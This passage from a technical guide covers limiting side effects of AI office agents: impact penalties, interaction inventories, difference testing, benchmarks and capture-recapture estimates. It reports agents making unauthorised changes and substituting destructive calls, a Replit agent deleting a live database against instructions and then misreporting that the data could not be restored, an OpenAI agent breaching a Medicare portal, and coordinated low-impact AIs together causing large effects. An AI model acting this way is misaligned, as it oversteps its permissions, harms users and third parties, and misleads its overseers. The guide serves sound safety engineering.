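Zhang and colleagues also describe *revertible* features, which the agent may change if it restores them before it finishes. For example, it may open a door if it closes it again. Under the office agent's 15-minute rule for opened tickets, a ticket's status is already much like a revertible feature.

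### Counting the plans that a change spoils

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses the list of facts that planning programs already use to describe a problem. Each fact is true or false, and each action can make some facts true and others false. In the paper's simplest definition, a side effect is any fact that the plan changes without the goal requiring it. The program can then look for the plan that changes the fewest facts.

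Such a count gives a broken vase the same weight as a moved chair. The researchers therefore add two definitions based on how a plan affects other agents in the same environment, whether people, robots or animals. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have achieved some goal before but no longer can. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if a different way would.

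These definitions need a second list that records who may have which goals. Each goal can have a weight for how likely or important it is, and a plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter those squares afterwards. If it drives straight to a factory, it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon from a fountain. With equal weights, this plan scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares on its way, and its best plan then scores 1.

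The experiment compared the definitions on ten problems, plus two copies of one problem with irrelevant objects added. Across the ten original problems, ordinary planning changed 77 facts, spoiled 40 of the 52 listed plans of other agents and blocked 6 of their 27 listed goals. Minimising changed facts reduced the changes to 50, but still spoiled 33 plans and blocked 4 goals. Protecting the listed plans directly reduced the number spoiled to 11, and protecting the listed goals reduced the number blocked to one. Protecting goals took 14 to 97 seconds of planning per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

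A program naturally does best on the measure it minimises, and Klassen and colleagues warn that the numbers depend heavily on the problems. Other agents gained little when the program changed fewer facts, and this result is more informative. In one problem, the program changed two facts instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

### Whether impact is a change in the world's state

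By October 2019, Turner had come to think that all lists of state features, including his own whitelist, were answers to the wrong question. He argued that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can achieve what they want, and that changes in the world matter only through this effect. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but affect nobody. A $20,000 bonus would matter just as much to a person who didn't know what money, or anything else, is made of.

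Suppose the support desk's company keeps four terabytes of encrypted backups that can only be unlocked with a 32-byte key file. If the agent deletes this file because it looks unused, the backups remain but nobody can restore them. If the agent rebuilds the index of the orders table, it rewrites several gigabytes, but every search still gives the same answer and nobody loses anything. Counting changed data would wrongly rank the rebuild as the larger impact, while Turner's account ranks the deletion as larger.

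Impact depends on what people can achieve, but that is hard to calculate, so AUP measures what the *agent* could still achieve instead. Klassen and colleagues show how the two can differ with the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach it, but shorter people can't. The office agent would create the same problem if it moved the price list to a folder that only its own account can open.

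An inventory doesn't have to describe only the state of files and databases, either. Kovalenko and Redchych already class an email as destructive because of its effect on the people who read it. The developer can add a column for who relies on each resource and what they use it for:

| Resource | Who relies on it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Backup key | The database administrator | Restoring any backup |
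| Queue of unopened tickets | The colleague on duty | Finding customers whom nobody has answered |
| Price list | The sales team | Quoting prices to customers |

This is a plain-language version of the list of agents and goals from *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. With it, the raters would give the key a high severity despite its size and see that the price list has to stay where the sales team can open it.

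The column answers most of Turner's objection, but it depends on people knowing what they rely on. The finance department may learn which folder its accounting program reads only when somebody moves that folder. An inventory that lists reliance will still be incomplete, so the agent also needs a rule for changes that nobody has listed.

### What each approach catches

| | Constraints from an inventory | Impact penalty |
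|---|---|---|
| What it needs | People who know the tools, the systems and who relies on them | A model that predicts the effects of actions, a baseline, a weight, and a list of goals or features |
| A severe interaction that somebody has listed | Stops it every time, if a program can recognise it | Allows it if the task reward is high enough |
| An effect that nobody has listed | Misses it | Catches it if the model represents the effect and the measure depends on it |
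| A harmful combination of calls | Misses it unless somebody wrote a constraint on the total or the information flow | Catches it if the model predicts the combined result |
| Accumulation across many agents | Misses it unless the agents share a budget | Misses it |

A penalty is therefore a poor way to protect the customer table, because a large enough reward could outweigh it. The company doesn't want that, and a plain prohibition has almost no downside. The penalty is more useful for combinations of actions. If opening the second latch makes a suitcase spring open, and the agent's model can predict this, the penalty will apply to the second action without anyone having to list the pair.

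Disclosure is an exception. If the agent tells a manufacturer when a customer's home will be empty, it can still do everything it could before. AUP would assign little or no penalty unless one of AUP's auxiliary goals depended on keeping that information secret, so the company needs to list a constraint on disclosing it.

Because of its baseline, the penalty misses accumulated harm. Suppose three agents are each running one of the long database queries that slow the web shop when two or more overlap. Each agent compares the present situation with one in which it alone does nothing. The other two queries would still be running and the shop would be just as slow, so each agent's penalty is zero. Only a comparison with no queries running would reveal the harm.

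In the overloaded calendar service, the penalty is slightly above zero, because the service answers 60% of all requests and would answer 60.01% without the office agent. Almost any task is worth more than such a small difference, and the same is true for each of the other 4,999 agents.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and they show how designers could use this deliberately. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each one's objective covers only the case where the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI's output has a low impact by its own measure. Both are in fact switched on, and together they deflect the asteroid.

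### A combined design for the office agent

The company can use constraints for what it has listed and a more cautious general rule for the rest. Before each call, the agent's harness would go through these steps:

1. It checks the firm constraints and blocks any call that violates one, however useful the call would be.
2. It predicts what the call will change, and lets the call through if the inventory lists all of those changes.
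3. If some changes are unlisted, it tells the agent to look for a plan without them.
4. If the agent finds no good alternative, it asks a member of staff about the few changes that affect which plan is best.
5. The developer records the answer in the inventory, so the agent doesn't have to ask again in the same circumstances.

For step 2, the harness can run a database command on a copy of the company's systems and compare the copy before and after. Suppose the agent wants to correct a misspelt town in the orders table. On the copy, 212 orders change as expected, but 212 emails also appear in the outbox, because the shop sends a notice whenever an address changes. This is within the limit of 500 recipients a day, so no constraint stops the command. But the inventory's entry for the command doesn't list these emails, so the head of support sees the prompt "This will also email 212 customers.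 Continue?"

The comparison has to cover the command's effects as well as its wording. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a command beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading from a database, isn't necessarily read-only, because it can call a function that changes something. If the harness can't test a call on a copy, it should treat the whole call as unlisted, much as their classifier puts unrecognised calls in the strictest class.

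At night, when nobody is there to answer, the harness could use a penalty instead. It subtracts a fixed amount from a plan's value for each unlisted change, and more if the inventory shows that somebody relies on the resource. For example, the agent may be able to prepare a report either by creating a new table, a plan worth 10, or by looking up forty orders one at a time, which is slower and so worth 8. If the new table is unlisted and the penalty is 3, the first plan's value falls to 7 and the agent takes the second. If the penalties are too high for every plan, the agent leaves the task until morning. Overman and Bayati extended this kind of penalty to language-model agents in 2026, using supplied scoring functions.

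The results for POLAR suggest that caution about unlisted changes can also hurt performance. At the simulated airline, POLAR helped the four models that had done worst without it, but the two that had done best lost 0.07 and 0.12 points of average reward. Kang and colleagues also wrote a version that asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, but they have comparative results only for refusals. A company with a capable agent should therefore prefer confirmation questions to automatic refusals when somebody is available to answer.

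The developer has to word the new entries narrowly, and each should state the table, the kind of change and the maximum number of emails. Otherwise, permission to email 212 customers about a misspelt town could be read as permission to email them after every correction. If the head of support allowed the emails only because the shop was quiet that day, the agent should ask again next time.

The company still needs listed constraints and common budgets for sending messages and using shared services, because a test on a copy doesn't show how customers will react or how much load other companies' agents create.

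## Testing the constraints and finding what the inventory missed

The developer has to test the agent against its constraints and also search for effects that the inventory leaves out, because an agent can obey all its constraints without their being the right ones. Suppose the office agent works for a month without breaking a constraint. If nobody had noticed that opening a ticket removes it from the queue, the agent could have lost a complaint every day that month.

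### Testing by difference

One method helps both to test the constraints and to find what the inventory missed. The developer copies the company's systems, records the copy's state, gives the agent a task there and records the state again. The developer then compares the two records and crosses off the changes that the task authorised. The remaining changes are side effects.

For example, someone asks the agent to move Thursday's review to Friday at ten, and the comparison shows four changes:

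| Change | Authorised | Breaks a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The review is on Friday at ten | Yes | No |
| The calendar has notified six guests | Yes, as part of any move | No |
| A guest has an email that mentions a colleague's hospital appointment | No | Yes |
| The sales team's room booking for Friday is gone | No | No |

The email shows that the gate failed to enforce the limit on private appointments. The lost booking breaks no constraint, so either the inventory has no entry for room bookings or the raters rated that entry as less serious than it is.

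Some changes have nothing to do with the agent, such as those made by a program that tidies the database every hour. The developer can run a second copy on which the agent does nothing, and subtract the changes that also appear there. This is the inaction baseline from work on impact regularisers, which is much easier to apply to a copy than to the real world.

The developer can also get the list of changes from the log of the agent's calls. The log includes changes that the agent reversed before it finished, such as a double charge that it refunded, which a comparison of states misses. But it leaves out automatic reactions, such as the emails that a calendar sends, so it is best to use both. Neither shows whether a message discloses something private, so the developer also has to check the outgoing messages.

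### Unauthorised changes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this kind of test on ordinary office requests. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. Each task comes with a starting state, a goal and an *authorisation set*, which lists the changes that the request permits. A program takes every successful change from the agent's log and replays the changes to see whether they meet the goal. It then works out the unauthorised changes as

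*W* \ (*A*_explicit ∪ *A*_implicit),

where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A*_explicit is what the user authorised, *A*_implicit is a small allowance for bookkeeping, and the backslash means "except for".

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software fault. Replying to the email is authorised. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on a linked ticket, which nobody had asked for. A test that checked only for the reply would have passed all four.

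The models met the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, people outside the organisation could see at least one of them. The rate of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and a model's success rate did not reliably predict it. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal almost equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

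| Type of task | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when she has sent two | 38.8% |
| Temptation to do more | Reply to a customer about an outage that also has an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Similar targets | Reply to the latest request, when another email looks much like it | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Move a review that outside partners attend | 6.5% |

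Most of the 12.8% comes from the 45 ambiguous tasks, which account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and also made an unauthorised change. In these tasks the agent should ask a question and change nothing, so the program has no goal to check and counts the goal as met in every run. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

The rate was also about twice as high where records were linked. It was 22.1% when the target belonged to something like a recurring series or an email thread, and 21.0% when related records were spread across several tools, compared with 11.0% and 9.4% in the other two groups of tasks. But the paper's figures imply that this difference comes entirely from the ambiguous tasks. Without them, the rate is 7.7% for linked records and 9.1% for the rest. Linked records apparently raise the rate by making ambiguity harder to notice.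 When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 76.1% and 62.2% of runs in the two linked groups, compared with 16.7% and 10.6% in the others. These figures are rough because the ambiguous tasks come from just 11 templates, but the office agent's tests should still include requests like "Close the valve ticket" when a customer has two valve tickets.

**What the authorisation set assumes.** SABENCH assumes that users permit only what they ask for, except that the agent may also mark a message as read after dealing with it. If the agent reschedules a review and sends new invitations to the outside partners, the program counts the invitations as unauthorised. But Doshi and colleagues derived a duty to tell every attendee about such a change. A company has to choose between these policies before testing, or its test will penalise the agent for obeying a constraint.

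The choice affects the result. If a request to change an object permits any other change to the same object, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3%. If only changes visible to outsiders count, it falls to 7.6%. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. A majority gave a clear answer on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six, the majority accepted a change that the program rejected. There was no majority on the remaining 28, so reasonable people disagree about what quite a few ordinary requests permit. The program records whether outsiders could see an unauthorised change, but not how much harm it did.

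The same test can show how much a constraint lowers an agent's success rate. One study instructed three models to stop and ask before writing to outsiders or to anything the user hadn't named. On 115 tasks, this reduced the share of runs with an unauthorised change by 52–71%, but the share that met the goal fell by 13–17 percentage points. Between 5% and 12% of runs still had an unauthorised change.

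An agent that always asked first would never make an unauthorised change, so the developer should count unnecessary questions too. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes, but it also asked unnecessary questions more often than any other model, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

### Searching for requests that cause harm

A developer's own test requests may be too easy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, had a program search for harder ones. It started from 200 harmless coding tasks, each with a test for whether the agent had solved it. The search went as follows:

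1. A language model makes a small change to a task's wording that leaves something open, and writes a second test that detects one particular harm.
2. An agent attempts the new version without seeing either test.
3. If the agent solves the task but causes the harm, the program keeps the new version.
4. Otherwise the language model revises it, up to a limit of five attempts.

The search produced 1,046 candidates, and the researchers kept the 150 that two AI judges rated highest. In one of these, the user asks for a script that adds one file's contents to another, without adding them again if the script is run twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change.

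Four models that were not used in the search solved 95.1% of the 150 tasks, but they solved only 37.0% of the tasks without causing the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks (98.7%) and also caused the harm most often while solving them (72.0% of all tasks).

These rates are far higher than a user would see in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which some agent had already caused harm. Human reviewers accepted only 84% of a sample of 25 tasks as valid, so some of the recorded harms probably come from faults in the tests. But each test checks only the final state for a single harm, so it misses any other damage.

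The office agent's developer could run such a search for each significant entry in the inventory, for instance by rewording requests about tickets until a ticket drops out of the queue. Because the search tests only for known dangers, the developer should also compare the complete states before and after each attempt to find unknown ones.

### Measuring what each tool changes

The comparison also works on tools by themselves. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) applied it to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test in which models use eight simulated services, including a file system and a travel agency. They ran each of the 128 functions from many starting states and compared the service before and after. They classed 79 functions as reads and 49 as writes. Repeating a call had a further effect for 16 of the writes, including the command that copies a file.

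Experiments couldn't settle which writes are destructive, so two people and two language models each judged this separately. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 functions. They disagreed, for example, about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data. Kovalenko and Redchych classed a function as destructive if any of the four did, which gave 24 destructive functions.

The office agent has only seven tools, so its developer could do the same quickly and would discover that "read ticket" changes a ticket's status. But a simulation reveals only the effects somebody built into it. In the leaderboard's services, contacting customer support changes nothing and placing an order doesn't reduce the account's balance.

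Kovalenko and Redchych then rescored logged conversations, failing any in which the model made a destructive call the task didn't need or wrongly repeated a write. On the basic set of 200 conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B's score fell from 77.0% to 62.5%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, overtaking it. The ranking of the 11 open models hardly changed.

When a function they needed was missing, models often used a destructive one in its place. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 48 unneeded destructive calls in the basic set and 104 in a set where the function it needed was missing for part of each conversation. After removing one of the office agent's tools, the developer should therefore test what the agent does instead.

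Kovalenko and Redchych added the Model Context Protocol's hints to the function descriptions, which made no measurable difference to any of eight models. Warnings that named the specific consequence worked better in Zhang's puzzles, so the wording may matter. Kovalenko and Redchych also added a scripted user who could answer the models' questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with approval for every such call. The models asked for missing details but hardly ever for permission, and nobody had told them to ask for it. Important confirmations therefore need to be enforced outside the model.

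### Estimating how many entries are missing

Tests can reveal individual gaps, but the developer also wants to know roughly how many remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked. Two teams can make a similar estimate by listing the agent's interactions independently and counting how many appear on both lists.

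Suppose one team lists 40 interactions, the other lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the interactions there are, then its 35 entries are 70% of the total, which must be 50. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of entries they share. Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different interactions, so about three are missing. A correction by Chapman for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives 49.9, which is practically the same.

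The formula assumes that a team is equally likely to find any interaction. Suppose that 40 interactions are obvious and 20 are obscure, and that each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 38 interactions, and about 33 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of about 44, and the teams together have found about 43. They would conclude that one interaction is missing when about 17 are.

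An interaction that neither team could think of doesn't affect any of the three numbers. If nobody on either team knows that the web shop shares the agent's mail quota, the estimate will be the same whether the shop shares it or not. The teams should therefore work from different material. One could read the tools' definitions while the other interviews the people who run the systems. But both teams have to cover all the systems. If one team took the calendar and email while the other took tickets and the database, they might share only 7 entries, and the formula would give 200.

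The teams also have to agree on which entries match. If a strict reader decided that four of the 28 shared entries describe different things, the estimate would rise from 50 to 58. The teams therefore have to settle the rule for splitting entries first.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). These estimates are useful because inspectors miss many faults. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review in which inspections found 57% of faults on average. In the paper's simulations, using Chapman's formula led to better decisions about whether to inspect a document again than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

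Results with real documents are less encouraging. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found that estimates of the number of faults tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a formula that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method gives low estimates, and they improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience.

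The office agent's developer should therefore treat 50 as a minimum, and have four or more people work separately if the company can spare them. A large gap between the estimate and the number found is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is only weak evidence that the inventory is complete.

**Actions that no log recorded.** Logs can also have gaps. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions the logs missed. The experiment replayed agents' sessions while parts of the logging system shut down and restarted. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions left no trace in the logs or in the final state of the systems. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults. In 269 of the remaining 277, an estimate that compared the logs with the final state gave a range that included the true number of actions. An estimate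 from the two logs alone did so in only 10 runs, because each outage affected both logs.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The range was then hardly any wider, but it included the true number only 18.7% of the time. This could happen with the office agent if its log tended to lose calendar searches, which change nothing that a comparison would reveal.

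### Deciding when to stop testing

The Good-Turing estimate can help a developer decide when to stop testing for new kinds of side effect. It estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 400 runs produce twelve kinds of unlisted effect, four of which occurred only once, the chance is about 4/400, or 1%.

A developer who recalculates this after every run and stops at the first low figure will too often stop by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. In its simplest form, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

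1 + λ(*u* − *Z*),

where *u* is the chance of a new failure that the developer is willing to accept, *Z* is 1 if the run shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is *u* or higher, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below *u*, however often the developer checked along the way.

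With *u* = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a run without a new failure multiplies the stake by 1.05, and a run with one multiplies it by 0.55. The developer can stop after 62 consecutive runs without a new failure, and each new failure adds about 12 runs. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so an early burst of failures doesn't delay the result too much.

Li and colleagues tried this method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The office agent's developer could run that many tests on a copy, but the test requests would have to resemble the ones staff actually make.

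The bet also doesn't account for how bad a failure is. If the agent deletes the customer table once in a million runs, several thousand tests will almost certainly not show it. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can deal with this. This is another reason to remove the permission, which prevents the deletion however rare it is.

### Checking the procedure against two incidents

Real accidents are a further test, because nobody designed them to suit the inventory. For each one, the developer can ask:

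1. Could someone have listed the interaction beforehand?
2. Would the raters have found it significant?
3. What constraint would have followed?
4. Would anything have enforced it?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a network for founders of software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

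An inventory would certainly have included this interaction, since the agent's account could write to the live database. Its severity would have been high. Its irreversibility depends on whether anyone had tested the backup, but a cautious rater who hadn't would have given it at least a 4, making the entry significant. The constraint would have been that the agent never deletes live data. Lemkin had already given the agent a stricter rule, but only in words, so the failure was in enforcement. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between the development and live databases, which works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

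In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government learned of it only in September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

No inventory would have named this portal, because an agent with open access to the internet can reach millions of sites. At most, a developer could have listed contact with any outside system and marked the effects as unknown. Raters who treat unknown effects as severe would have found that entry significant, but raters who asked how often the agent had broken into anything might not have. The obvious constraint is that the agent may contact only approved sites. A network filter can enforce this, but the constraint would also prevent any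 task that needs the open web. For such tasks, the developer would need a rule against entering systems without their owner's permission, which is much harder for a program to check.

The delay suggests adding a constraint to tell the owner of an affected system within a few days. A developer would arrive at this constraint from an inventory column on who can notice an effect, because the owner may not notice it without being told.

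The inventory would have helped less in the Medicare case than in Lemkin's, where the dangerous channel was narrow and known. Two cases are too few to show how common each type is. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. A developer could ask the same questions about all of them.

Hindsight can bias the developer toward answering yes to the first two questions, so it is fairer to check what the inventory contained the day before the incident. For another company's accident, the developer can describe the agent's tools to a colleague who hasn't heard of the case and see whether the colleague lists the interaction.

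### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory is accurate only for the agent and systems that somebody examined. ISO 14001 makes firms review their registers when their activities change, and an agent's developer needs a similar list of occasions:

| What changes | What to review |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool | The tool's own entries, and whether it offers a way around an existing constraint |
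| An account gets new credentials or wider permissions | Every entry for the tools that use the account |
| Someone reconfigures a connected system | The list of automatic reactions |
| The company switches to a more capable model | Unlisted channels, combinations of calls and ratings of likelihood |
| An incident occurs, or a test shows an unlisted change | The entry concerned, and others that rest on the same assumption |

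The company can automate some of this, for example by preventing the harness from starting if the agent's tools or permissions differ from those in the inventory. That check can't detect that an administrator has set the shop to send a text message whenever an order changes, so the developer should also repeat the comparison on a copy every few months.

A new model requires a review even when the tools stay the same, because an inventory entry records what can follow from an interaction, and that depends partly on what the agent is able to do with it. Suppose the old model used its read-only access to the database for simple searches. A better model might combine orders, delivery dates and tickets to work out which customers are away from home, and then mention this in an email. The database tool's entry therefore needs to include this new impact.

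A stronger model can also carry out longer series of calls, so new combinations become possible. It may get around a constraint in a way its predecessor never found, as we would expect from Arbital's argument about blocked strategies. And the company will probably give it more work with less supervision, which raises the likelihood of every effect even if the model makes fewer mistakes per task.

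More capable models are not necessarily more careful. The tasks that Chen and colleagues found with weaker agents also exposed failures in stronger ones.

The developer can keep the irreversibility ratings when changing models, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone whichever model takes it, and can start with the entries marked "unknown". Before the switch, the new model should repeat the old test tasks on a copy, including every request that once produced an unlisted change. Any change that the old model never made is a candidate for a new entry.
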